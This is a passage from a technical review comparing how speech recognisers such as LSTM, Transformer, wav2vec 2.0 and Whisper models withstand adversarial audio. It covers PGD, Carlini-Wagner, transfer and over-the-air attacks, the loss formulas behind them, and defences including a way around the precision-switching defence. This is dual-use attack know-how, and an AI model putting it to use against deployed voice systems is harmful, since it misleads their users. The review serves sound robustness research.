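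The Mandarin results also match the 2022 ranking, in which wav2vec 2.0 needed somewhat more noise than SpeechBrain's own Transformers. The difference in Mandarin is about 10 dB. Both Mandarin models have Transformer encoders, so the type of layer cannot explain the difference.

Pizarro and colleagues reached the target on 98 of 100 recordings with each English LSTM, while Olivier and Raj had earlier reached it on only 66 of 100 with their LSTM encoder-decoder. Chance can hardly explain the difference, since 66% is far below the 95% confidence interval for 98 successes in 100, which is about 93% to 99%.

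Shorter recordings may be one reason, because a small risk of error at each token adds up over a long sentence. If each token had a 99% chance of matching the attacker's target, independently of the others, a 10-token target would succeed 90% of the time and a 40-token target only 67%. The targets were also closer in length to the original transcripts than in 2022, when Olivier and Raj had three sentences to choose from. Whatever the cause, LSTM encoder-decoders again required extra noise, but their low success rate in 2022 is not a fixed property of the architecture.

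Pizarro and colleagues then ran the two-stage attack that hides noise from human hearing. Its success rates were the same, but its effect on the noise depended on the model. On the English Transformer, the noise peak rose by 16 dB, while segmental SNR fell by only 2 dB. On the LSTM without a language model, the peak rose by just over 1 dB. A likely reason is that the second stage penalises only noise above the masking threshold. The first stage had left the noise on the Transformer very faint, so the optimiser could make it louder without penalty. The gap between the two models' noise peaks shrank from 20 dB to 6 dB, but their segmental SNRs still differed by more than 10 dB. Comparing architectures by noise peak therefore gives quite different results under the two attacks, which are usually treated as interchangeable.

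### PGD at 25 dB

For PGD, Pizarro and colleagues fixed the SNR at 25 dB. The table gives the word error rates of the English models under this and other conditions:

| Condition | LSTM, 1,000 tokens | LSTM, 5,000 tokens, language model | Transformer, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 5.4% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Background noise and room echo | 8.5% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| PGD, 25 dB | 95% | 100% | 102% |
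| PGD, 10 dB | 107% | 108% | 109% |
| Genetic attack | 24.5% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| Kenansville, 25 dB | 7.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Kenansville, 15 dB | 21.0% | 19.9% | 13.7% |
| Kenansville, 10 dB | 49.8% | 49.3% | 40.7% |

The paper is inconsistent about which transcript it measures error rates against for the untargeted attacks. One caption names the model's own transcript of the clean recording, but the appendix gives the same numbers as error rates against the true transcript. The choice makes little difference because the model makes so few errors on clean speech.

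Under PGD at 25 dB, the Transformer's error rate was 7 points higher than the first LSTM's and 2 points higher than the second's. All three models got every sentence and almost every word wrong, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

The 2022 ranking concerned how quickly the error rate rises as the noise gets louder, so testing it requires fainter noise than Pizarro and colleagues used. Their main results are at 25 dB, and their appendix adds only 10 dB, where the noise is louder still and the three models lie within 2 points of each other. They chose 25 dB because it pushed every model above 50% with less noise, which is sensible for testing a detector but makes the models hard to tell apart. SpeechBrain's Transformer had already got about three quarters of the words wrong at 35 dB in Olivier and Raj's Whisper study, so at 25 dB it would probably fail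 almost completely, even if it withstands fainter noise better than an LSTM. The 2024 figures therefore don't confirm the Transformer's advantage under PGD, and they are only weak evidence against it.

### Attacks without gradients

The Transformer did have an advantage under the two attacks that do not use gradients. Under the genetic attack, its error rate was at least 6 points lower than either LSTM's. In 2022 the corresponding gap between the encoder-decoders was 3.9 points. Part of the new gap may come from the genetic attack's noise, which had the same peak on all three models but was about 2 dB fainter on the Transformer by segmental SNR.

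The Kenansville attack allows a cleaner comparison because its changes to the audio don't depend on the model, so all three English models received identical audio. The Transformer made the fewest errors at every setting, and at 10 dB its error rate was about 9 points lower than that of either LSTM.

General tolerance of noise does not explain the Transformer's better result under the genetic attack. When Pizarro and colleagues added recorded background noise and room echoes to the same 100 recordings, the Transformer's error rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%, and it became the least accurate of the three models. The error rate of the LSTM with a language model rose only from 4.2% to 5.7%.

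On the Mandarin recordings, wav2vec 2.0 did better than the Transformer under every untargeted attack, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean speech. Under the genetic attack, wav2vec 2.0's error rate was 36% and the Transformer's was 44%. The rates were 22% and 44% under Kenansville at 15 dB, and 90% and 126% under PGD at 25 dB, where the Transformer's errors included many inserted words. Olivier and Raj also found their wav2vec 2.0 models the most resistant to the genetic attack. Pretraining could explain wav2vec 2.0's advantage, but the Mandarin models also differ in output stage and vocabulary.

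Kenansville at 25 dB had little effect on LibriSpeech, consistent with the 2022 finding that it does no significant damage above 20 dB. It had a larger effect on Common Voice, where the Italian model's error rate rose from 15.7% to 21.0%. This fits Olivier and Raj's suggestion about difficult recordings, since the Italian model was the least accurate of the seven before the attack.

### Two LSTMs as far apart as an LSTM and a Transformer

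Pizzi and colleagues tested whether training on noisy speech also protects a model from adversarial noise. They used only the Carlini-Wagner attack, so their results apply to only one side of the 2022 reversal. Their comparison is better controlled in one respect, because they trained all the models on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech, although wav2vec 2.0's pretrained encoder may have already been trained on more of the corpus.

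They tested four architectures. Two are LSTM-type encoder-decoders with the same kind of CRDNN encoder, which the paper calls seq2seq 1 and seq2seq 2. The first outputs 5,000 word pieces and uses a Transformer language model. The second outputs 1,000 and uses a recurrent language model. The attack ran for 3,000 iterations on each of 300 recordings. These are the results for models trained without any noise or other alterations to the audio:

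| Model | Clean WER | Success rate | Iterations to first success | Speech peak over noise peak | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 5,000 tokens | 8.2% | 88.3% | 454 | 27.2 dB | 9.3 dB |
| LSTM, 1,000 tokens | 9.2% | 98.3% | 107 | 42.0 dB | 19.4 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 3.1% | 100% | 155 | 35.4 dB | 18.5 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 9.9% | 100% | 19 | 56.3 dB | 28.9 dB |

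The Transformer was again the easiest model to attack. The attack first produced the target sentence after an average of 19 iterations, and the loudest sample of the final noise was about 0.15% of the speech peak. On the LSTM with 5,000 tokens, the loudest sample was 4.4% of the peak, almost 30 times as much.

The number of iterations shows how quickly the attack finds a solution while the noise limit is still loose. It also affects the final noise level, because a late first success leaves fewer iterations for reducing the noise, and later successes may also come more slowly. A longer run could therefore shrink some of the difference in noise. But speed is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The attack first succeeded on the LSTM with 1,000 tokens only 48 iterations sooner than on wav2vec 2.0, out of 3,000, yet the noise peak was 6.6 dB lower for the LSTM.

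The two LSTMs are 14.8 dB apart by the peak-based measure. The LSTM with 1,000 tokens, on which the attack worked better, is 14.3 dB from the Transformer. The two gaps are also similar by segmental SNR, at 10.0 and 9.5 dB. So two models with the same kind of encoder and the same training data can differ as much as an LSTM and a Transformer do. The attack's success rates on the two LSTMs also differ by more than chance would explain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 84% to 92% and 96% to 99%.

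Whether the LSTM was harder to attack than wav2vec 2.0 depended on which LSTM was used. The LSTM with 5,000 tokens was clearly harder to attack, as in 2022. For the one with 1,000 tokens, the attack needed no more noise than for wav2vec 2.0, and slightly less by segmental SNR. This comparison therefore does not support a general claim that LSTMs are harder than Transformer-based models to attack with Carlini-Wagner.

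Vocabulary size does not consistently explain the difference between the LSTMs, because the English LSTMs in *DistriBlock* fall in the opposite order. The attack needed slightly fainter noise on the model with 5,000 tokens than on the one with 1,000. In both papers the language model changed along with the vocabulary, so neither pair separates their effects.

The four English LSTMs in the two papers range from 9.3 to 19.4 dB in segmental SNR. The two English Transformers have similar values, 27.9 and 28.9 dB, even though the one trained on 100 hours made three times as many errors on clean speech as the one in *DistriBlock*. Pizzi and colleagues also found no clear connection between a model's accuracy on clean speech and the attack's success rate. The Transformer encoder-decoder was easier to attack than every LSTM encoder-decoder in these papers, but the gap ranges from 8.5 to 19.6 dB,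 depending mostly on the choice of LSTM.

### Training on altered speech

Pizzi and colleagues also trained each architecture in two other ways. One version learned from recordings that they had slowed down or sped up by 5%. The other learned from recordings with the same speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. The table gives the success rate and segmental SNR of the attack on each version:

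| Model | No alterations | Speed changes | Speed changes, noise and reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 5,000 tokens | 88.3%, 9.3 dB | 86.0%, 9.5 dB | 74.0%, 6.7 dB |
| LSTM, 1,000 tokens | 98.3%, 19.4 dB | 99.6%, 18.8 dB | 96.0%, 15.9 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100%, 18.5 dB | 99.6%, 14.1 dB | 100%, 18.3 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100%, 28.9 dB | 100%, 27.2 dB | 100%, 27.6 dB |

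Training on noisy recordings made both LSTMs harder to attack. The attacker needed about 3 dB more noise, and the attack's success rate against the 5,000-token model fell by 14 percentage points. The Transformer gained little and wav2vec 2.0 almost nothing, so the paper's conclusion that robustness improved "across the board" is too strong. The training also did little for the Transformer's error rate on speech with background noise, which fell only from 19.9% to 18.9%, while the 5,000-token LSTM's fell from 19.5% to 11.5%.

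Training with speed changes alone produced the largest change in noise level, forcing the attacker to use 4.5 dB more noise on wav2vec 2.0. This gain vanished in the version trained with the same speed changes plus background noise. If the speed changes protected the model, some of the gain should have remained. There was only one model per training method, so the 4.5 dB may partly reflect chance differences between training runs of the same architecture. Repeated runs would be needed to tell.

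## Whisper and later recognisers

Pizzi and colleagues found that training on noisy speech did little to protect a Transformer from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but they had only 100 hours of audio. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied and often noisy recordings in many languages. Whisper is a Transformer encoder-decoder that comes in five sizes, from "tiny", with 39 million parameters, to "large", with 1.55 billion. The four smaller sizes each come in an English-only and a multilingual version, and the large model is multilingual only. Olivier and Raj attacked all nine models and used SpeechBrain's Transformer as a baseline.

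### The first token

Whisper's first token was hard to change with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because teacher forcing helps only with later tokens. After "thank", a decoder is likely to output "you" almost regardless of the audio, but the noise alone has to produce the first word.

The ordinary loss gives all tokens equal weight. Olivier and Raj gave the first one more, which in outline changes the loss to

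$$\text{Loss} = -w \log P(t_1 \mid x+\delta) - \sum_{i=2}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid x+\delta,\ t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

with w greater than 1. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and the current noise gives the first a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.6. One change to the noise would raise the first token to 0.3, which lowers the ordinary loss by 1.10. Another would raise the other nine to 0.7, which lowers it by 1.39. The optimiser prefers the second change, although the transcript would still begin with the wrong word. With w = 2, raising the first token lowers the loss by 2.20, so the optimiser works on that token instead.

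Multilingual Whisper models also predict the language of the audio before they transcribe it. Olivier and Raj attacked this prediction separately, because an error in it is likely to make the whole transcript wrong. They ran this attack for only 30 steps, compared with 2,000 for the attack on a full target sentence. The signal-to-noise ratio was 45 dB, which means the noise had about 0.6% of the amplitude of the speech.

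### Results by model size

For untargeted PGD, Olivier and Raj used 200 steps, each a tenth as long as the noise limit. The table compares the smallest and largest multilingual models with the baseline:

| Model | True WER under PGD at 35 dB | Carlini-Wagner successes | SNR of Carlini-Wagner noise | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 75.9% | 17 of 17 | 37 dB | 1.4% |
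| Whisper tiny | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB | 1.5% |
| Whisper large | 45% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB | 4.7% |

The paper's results table gives the PGD limit as 35 dB, but its text gives 30 dB, which would allow noise 1.8 times as strong. The discrepancy affects comparisons with other studies more than comparisons between the models in the table.

Whisper large is much harder to disrupt than Whisper tiny under PGD, and making it output a chosen sentence takes about three times as much noise. The success rate does not distinguish the two models. Tiny and the SpeechBrain Transformer needed almost the same amount of noise to output a chosen sentence, but their error rates under PGD differ by 27 points. Some of that gap comes from words that tiny inserted, since its error rate is above 100%.

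The intermediate sizes make the success rate look stranger still:

| Multilingual model | Parameters | Successes out of 17 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 14 | 82% | 59% to 94% |
| Base | 74 million | 13 | 76% | 53% to 90% |
| Small | 244 million | 9 | 53% | 31% to 74% |
| Medium | 769 million | 11 | 65% | 41% to 83% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 14 | 82% | 59% to 94% |

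By this measure the small model is the most robust, and the largest is no more robust than the smallest. But the intervals are wide, and those for 9 and 14 successes overlap by 15 percentage points. If two equally vulnerable models were each tested on a separate set of 17 recordings, chance would produce a gap of at least five successes about one time in seven. The sample was small because the attack takes about 25 minutes per recording on Whisper medium with an Nvidia A100, compared with two minutes for PGD.

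The attack's settings also changed with model size. Olivier and Raj weighted the penalty on noise energy by c = 0.25 for tiny and base and by c = 1 for the larger models. A heavier penalty favours quiet noise over reaching the target. The biggest drop in success, from 76% to 53%, comes where c quadruples. The change in c cannot explain why large needed more noise than tiny, because a heavier penalty should have made the noise quieter.

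The success criterion is also unclear. According to the paper's text, an attack succeeds only if the noise has an SNR above 30 dB, yet the average for large is 26.6 dB. The caption of the results table defines success by the transcript alone and describes the SNR as an average over successful examples. If the caption is right, some of the 14 successes on large had SNRs below 30 dB and would not count under the criterion in the text. Alternatively, the average may include the three failed attacks on large, which would then have to average about 11 dB or less. That is possible if those attacks never reached the stage of reducing their noise.

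### Carlini-Wagner with more steps

Whisper's resistance to targeted attacks largely disappeared in a later test with twice as many iterations. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 4,000 iterations on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different target sentence. They attacked three other types of recogniser and a Whisper model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Their implementation follows the one Olivier and Raj used to compare seven models, so it shares any faults in that attack.

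They trained each type of model three times, once in each of three number formats. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but stores them less precisely. The table gives the success rate and segmental SNR when the attacker and the model used the same format:

| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-type encoder-decoder | 100%, 13.3 dB | 99%, 15.9 dB | 100%, 17.2 dB |
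| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100%, 18.5 dB | 100%, 17.9 dB | 100%, 17.5 dB |
| Whisper | 100%, 26.4 dB | 92%, 31.9 dB | 100%, 26.3 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100%, 28.4 dB | 100%, 28.4 dB | 100%, 28.3 dB |

The attack reached every target on two of the three Whisper models. The failures in the earlier study were therefore not inherent to the architecture, although the additional training on LibriSpeech may have made these models easier to attack. In FP32 and BF16, the attack needed only about 2 dB more noise against Whisper than against the ordinary Transformer.

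These results also show roughly how much models of the same type differ between training runs. The three LSTM-type models span 3.9 dB, partly because of the number format, while the three Transformers are almost identical. Even the easiest LSTM-type model to attack needed 11 dB more noise than the hardest Transformer, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two designs.

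The study's main purpose was to test a defence that switches the number format when the model transcribes. Switching barely affects the Transformer's accuracy on ordinary speech, where its error rate rises from 2.15% in FP32 to 2.17% in BF16, but it breaks many adversarial examples. When Pizarro and colleagues computed the noise in FP32 and then ran the same model in BF16, the attack still produced the exact target on only 17 of 100 recordings for wav2vec 2.0, 23 for the LSTM-type model, 39 for Whisper and 43 for the Transformer.

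The Carlini-Wagner attack reduces the noise until the model only just outputs the target, so small rounding differences can undo the attack. How badly an example breaks depends on the type of output. Assuming targets of average length, the transcripts that no longer matched had a word error rate against the target of about 31% on wav2vec 2.0 and about 108% on Whisper, where almost nothing of the target remained. A possible explanation is that an early error can spread through the transcript from Whisper's decoder but not through wav2vec 2.0's CTC output.

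An attacker who knows about the defence can get around it by lowering the average loss over all three formats. On German wav2vec 2.0 models, such attacks always reached the target, with noise only 1 to 2.4 dB louder by segmental SNR.

Playing the audio through a loudspeaker is a harder test of the noise's stability, and none of Carlini and Wagner's 2018 examples survived it. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, adapted their method by computing the loss in more than 700 simulated rooms at every iteration. He also shifted the audio randomly in time and simulated the frequency limits of speakers and microphones. In the best experiment, wav2vec 2.0 output the exact target on 4 of 10 playbacks of the same audio, with an average target WER of 9%.

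That attack included a penalty for audible noise. Without the penalty, no playback succeeded and target WER was 44%. Protopopov presents this as an unexpected benefit of hiding the noise, although listeners could still hear it. However, the version with the penalty also took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour without it. The algorithm raises the penalty only after the attack has succeeded in every simulated room, so a higher penalty always comes with a longer search. The extra optimisation could therefore explain the improvement.

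### PGD on Conformers, transducers and pretrained models

Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven models did not include a transducer. A transducer outputs symbols and blanks as it moves through the frames, as CTC does, but each prediction also depends on the text so far. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which Raj also co-authored, included a transducer in a broad robustness test that also covered echo, accents and background noise.

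Their untargeted PGD attack raised the loss on the true transcript. The table shows how many points it added to the error rate on English speech, averaged over several datasets and noise levels from 10 to 40 dB:

| Model | Output | Clean WER | Increase under PGD in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | CTC | 6.0% | 71.2 |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | Transducer | 5.9% | 69.1 |
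| Canary, 1 billion parameters | Attention decoder | 6.0% | 61.7 |
| Whisper base | Attention decoder | 9.6% | 88.5 |
| Whisper medium | Attention decoder | 7.9% | 56.6 |
| Whisper large | Attention decoder | 8.0% | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 7.7% | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 8.4% | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 9.7% | 31.1 |

Parakeet and Canary are Nvidia recognisers with a faster variant of the Conformer encoder. The CTC and transducer versions of Parakeet have the same size and nearly the same clean accuracy, and they differ by only 2 points under attack, so the transducer offered little extra protection. Canary, which has an attention decoder, did about 10 points better than the CTC version of Parakeet. Olivier and Raj's comparison found the same order, but Canary is a separately trained multilingual model, so its decoder is only one possible reason.

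Whisper again became harder to disrupt as it got larger. The CTC models built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two encoders pretrained on speech without transcripts, were the hardest to disrupt. The paper concludes that CTC models withstand adversarial attacks better than encoder-decoders do, but most of its evidence for this comes from wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives. Parakeet's CTC version was more fragile than Canary and the two larger Whisper models, so CTC output alone does not make a model robust.

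Averaging over noise levels hides the range in which models differ most. For example, one model's error rate could rise by 100 points at 10, 20 and 30 dB but not at all at 40 dB, while another's could rise by 75 points at every level. Both would have an average increase of 75 points, but the second would be far easier to disrupt with faint noise.

*TransferBreaker* fixed the SNR at 27 dB and attacked two Whisper models and two pretrained CTC models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Its version of PGD runs for 50 steps and adds momentum, meaning that each step follows a running sum of past gradients:

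$$m_{k+1} = 0.9\, m_k + \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1} \qquad\qquad \delta_{k+1} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(m_{k+1})\big)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the true transcript. If the loss has not improved for ten steps, the attack halves the step size α.

The word error rate exceeded 100% for every model in every language, so it says little about which model is more robust. The character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters, separates them better:

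| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 83% | 87% | 85% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 79% | 89% | 80% |
| MMS, 1 billion parameters, CTC | 64% | 85% | 67% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, multilingual, CTC | 55% | 63% | 67% |

MMS is a recogniser for more than 1,000 languages that also uses wav2vec-style pretraining. The attack damaged Whisper's transcripts more than those of multilingual wav2vec 2.0 in all three languages. Shah and colleagues found the same ranking using a different version of PGD and other languages. The difference in character errors may partly reflect Whisper's tendency to output fluent but unrelated text under attack.

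Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training a model on its own adversarial examples, removed the consistent gap. After this training, a white-box PGD attack caused word error rates of 57.0% for Whisper medium and 54.1% for wav2vec 2.0 in Polish, but 57.8% for Whisper and 61.6% for wav2vec 2.0 in Portuguese.

The university poster *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Parveez) also concludes that Whisper is more vulnerable than wav2vec 2.0. On 113 LibriSpeech clips, it reports PGD success rates of 99.1% for Whisper and 85.5% for wav2vec 2.0. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded almost always on both models, with average SNRs of 23.8 dB for Whisper and 18.9 dB for wav2vec 2.0. The poster's conclusion agrees with the larger studies but adds little to their evidence, because the poster does not define success and its rates for wav2vec 2.0 do not correspond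 to a whole number of clips out of 113.

*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) used PGD as a baseline for its own attack, which alters synthetic speech without using the recogniser's gradients. PGD succeeded on all 100 sentences with Whisper tiny, in about 16 seconds each, but any change to the transcript counted as success, which also limits what can be learned from the test. Ten listeners rated the audio quality of a sample of the PGD clips at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for the unaltered speech. The paper gives no SNR, so its result cannot be compared with the error rates for Whisper tiny at 35 dB.

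None of these studies ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a Conformer or a transducer. Shah and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, so their results do not show how much noise is needed to make Parakeet or Canary output a chosen sentence. The nearest evidence for Conformers is Das and Chau's targeted PGD attack, which used a fixed noise limit rather than searching for the faintest noise that works. The studies also did not attack any recogniser built on a large language model, in which a speech encoder passes its vectors to the language model, which writes the transcript. Such a model predicts which words follow one another much more strongly than an ordinary speech decoder does. That could make an implausible target harder to reach, or make the rest of a fluent target easier to produce once the model has output the opening words.

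## Whether noise made for one architecture fools another

White-box attacks show how much noise it takes to fool one model, but not whether that noise exploits a weakness other models share. Researchers check this with a transfer test. They compute the noise on a source model, then give the same altered audio to a receiving model whose weights the attack never used. If the receiving model also fails, the two probably rely on some of the same features of the sound. If it transcribes the recording correctly, the noise depended on something peculiar to the source.

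For an untargeted attack, even a weak resemblance between models can be enough. Take noise that moves each of n audio samples by ε in the direction that raises the source's loss. Suppose that the receiving model's loss responds linearly, with gradients of equal size m at every sample, and that the two models' gradients have the same sign at a share p of the samples. The receiving model's loss then rises by

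$$\varepsilon m n\,(2p-1)$$

The effects cancel at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.6 the loss rises a fifth as much as it would under noise made for the receiving model. A targeted attack has less room for error, because the receiving model must output every word of a chosen sentence.

Loud noise of any kind causes errors. A high error rate on a model the noise was not made for is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only if unrelated noise of the same strength causes fewer errors.

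### Between LSTMs and Transformers

In 2021 Żelasko and colleagues tested noise made for DeepSpeech 2 on the Espresso Transformer, and noise made for the Transformer on DeepSpeech 2. Without an attack, DeepSpeech 2 had an error rate of 10.9% and the Transformer had one of 4.4%.

| Attack and measure | DeepSpeech 2, own noise | DeepSpeech 2, noise from Espresso | Espresso, own noise | Espresso, noise from DeepSpeech 2 |
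|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 0.001, true WER | 34.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| PGD at 0.001, true WER | 46.4% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Targeted attack, true WER | 102.4% | 81.2% | 102.6% | 17.9% |
| Targeted attack, target WER | 5.1% | 99.5% | 4.0% | 102.3% |

Neither model output the sentences that the attack had produced on the other. The noise made for Espresso still ruined most of DeepSpeech 2's transcripts, but it was loud. The noise made for DeepSpeech 2 was much fainter, and it raised Espresso's error rate to 17.9%. Random noise that was at least as strong on average raised it only to 11.9%. Part of the 17.9% may therefore come from a weakness that the two models share, though the difference is 6 points on 100 recordings.

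PGD noise made for DeepSpeech 2 harmed Espresso as much as PGD noise made for Espresso itself, which is another sign that the seven-step search on the label-smoothed model was poor.

Olivier and Raj tested seven pairs from their 2022 comparison, with PGD at 25 dB and with the Carlini-Wagner attack:

| Source | Receiving model | What the two share | True WER, PGD | Target WER, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
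| LSTM CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | Encoder weights | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | Training data | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | Training data | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | Pretrained encoder | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | Pretrained encoder | 84.4% | 61.1% |
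| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | Pretraining method | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | Pretraining method | 37.5% | 62.7% |

PGD noise computed on the LSTM's CTC output completely broke the encoder-decoder model with the same encoder. An attacker can therefore disrupt that model without computing gradients through its decoder, where Olivier and Raj suspected gradient masking. They did not run the same test on the Transformer pair, so it is unknown whether its decoder can be bypassed as easily.

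They also attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base encoder directly, before any fine-tuning. With no transcript to work from, the attack looked for noise that moves the encoder's representation c of the recording as far as possible from its original value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2$$

At 20 dB, this noise raised the error rates of the two base models fine-tuned from that encoder to 82% and 96%. The error rate of the large wav2vec 2.0 model, which has different weights, stayed at 10%.

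The wav2vec noise gives a rough baseline for the LSTM and Transformer encoder-decoders, since the attack that produced it used neither model. It raised the LSTM's error rate to 6.9% at 30 dB and 23.5% at 20 dB. Noise made for the Transformer raised it to 14.1% at 25 dB, which lies between these values and so need not reflect a shared weakness. The wav2vec noise raised the Transformer's error rate to only 8.4% at 20 dB, but noise made for the LSTM raised it to 34.3% at 25 dB, with little more than half the amplitude. Some of the weaknesses PGD exploits in the LSTM therefore seem to exist in the Transformer too, but there is no sign of transfer in the other direction. The baseline is imperfect because the wav2vec noise had a peak limit and the PGD noise an L2 limit.

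Carlini-Wagner noise failed to transfer even between the two LSTM models with the same encoder. The noise only just produces the target transcription on the source model, so a small difference between models can stop it from working. Noise made on the base wav2vec models partly worked on another wav2vec model, even though it was 12 dB fainter than the noise made on the LSTM CTC model.

Fine-tuning does not remove a base model's vulnerability to adversarial noise. In *TransferBreaker*, untargeted noise computed on public base models raised the average error rate of their fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%, at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The effect persisted after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Two of the four base models were Whisper models, which OpenAI trained on transcribed speech, so untargeted noise can transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions even without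 self-supervised pretraining.

### Self-supervised pretraining

Until 2022, targeted noise had rarely transferred between large recognisers. Olivier and colleagues cite work by Abdullah and colleagues that found no transfer even between DeepSpeech 2 models trained in the same way. *Watch What You Pretrain For* examined why wav2vec 2.0 was an exception.

To make the noise transfer to other models, the attack lowered the summed loss of two source models, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps. It then kept the noise that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. The attack held the noise limit fixed at about 30 dB and kept dropout on. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network at each step, which stops the noise from depending on a few units. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the source models, but the noise no longer transferred.

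Olivier and colleagues made 85 such recordings and gave them to 12 other models. They define success rate as 100% minus the word error rate against the target. A rate of 80% therefore means about four fifths of the words matched the target, though few full sentences may have matched exactly.

| Receiving models | Number | 100% minus target WER | True WER, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light audiobooks | 6 | 50% to 81% | 100% |
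| Pretrained on other or additional speech | 2 | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The last group includes SpeechBrain's LSTM-type model at 5.9% and its Transformer at 6.5%. The source models have Transformer encoders, but their noise steered the ordinary Transformer no better than it steered the LSTM-type model.

As untargeted noise, the same recordings caused many errors in both models, with true WERs of 86% for the LSTM-type model and 91% for the Transformer. These figures need some caution because they fell to 77% and 76% with louder noise, at 22 dB, which would normally cause more errors.

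Olivier and colleagues compared two groups of wav2vec 2.0 networks to isolate the effect of pretraining. The networks' developers had pretrained one group on 60,000 or 960 hours of speech, and the researchers trained the other from scratch on transcribed speech alone. They scored the results by character, a measure on which two unrelated sentences can match by up to about 20%. The table leaves out pairs fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder and includes only pretrained sources fine-tuned on 960 hours.

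| Source | On pretrained models | On models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 25% to 47% | 7% to 11% |
| Trained from scratch | 2% to 4% | 19% to 23% |

All of these models are Transformer encoders with CTC output, so sharing an architecture is not enough for targeted attacks to transfer. However, the models trained from scratch were less accurate than usual. The larger one had a word error rate of 9.1% on clean speech, compared with 3.0% for a similar model trained by wav2vec 2.0's developers.

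One comparison nearly removes this difference in accuracy. A pretrained base model fine-tuned on ten hours of transcribed speech had an error rate of 11.1%, and the base model trained from scratch had an error rate of 11.3%. Noise made for the large model pretrained on 60,000 hours had a character-level success rate of 42.7% on the pretrained base model and 7.2% on the one trained from scratch. But noise made for the ten-hour model had a success rate of only 5.7% on that large model, so pretraining does not guarantee that a model's noise will transfer.

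Olivier and colleagues explain the results by how much the models' learned features overlap. They build on work on image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial noise exploits real but fragile patterns in the training data. Noise transfers if two models have learned the same patterns. Speech is redundant enough that a person can still follow it after most frequencies have been filtered out. A recogniser trained only to transcribe can therefore ignore much of the signal, and two such models may rely on different parts of it. Self-supervised training hides stretches of the recording and makes the network predict them from the rest, which should require it to learn many more features, including the ones that other pretrained models learn.

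On this account, a more specific target should transfer less well, because the noise must control more features at once. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers that differed only in their random seeds, and made noise to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. It worked at least 96% of the time on the model it was made for and an average of 18% of the time on the other four. They also attacked image classifiers with noise meant to put the k most probable labels in a chosen order. With k = 1, the noise succeeded on a second classifier more than 30% of the time. As k grew, this fell towards 10%, the rate expected by chance, while success on the original classifier stayed above 95%.

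These experiments support the claim about specific targets, but they do not show that pretraining increases overlap between recognisers, which Olivier and colleagues considered too difficult to measure. Shared pretraining data could also contribute, since the models with the highest success rates were all trained on the same kind of audiobooks as the source models. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* that noise transfers better if the attack also aligns it with low-level features from speech representation models, which offers some indirect support for the idea of shared features.

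### Between CTC models and Whisper

Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its decoder, its training and the form in which it receives sound. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found that noise made for self-supervised CTC models had almost no effect on it. Their attack is meant for live speech. A network listens to the first one to four seconds of a recording, receives a language model's guess at the next words, and produces three seconds of untargeted noise at 20 dB. The table gives the range of true WER over 12 combinations of listening time and delay:

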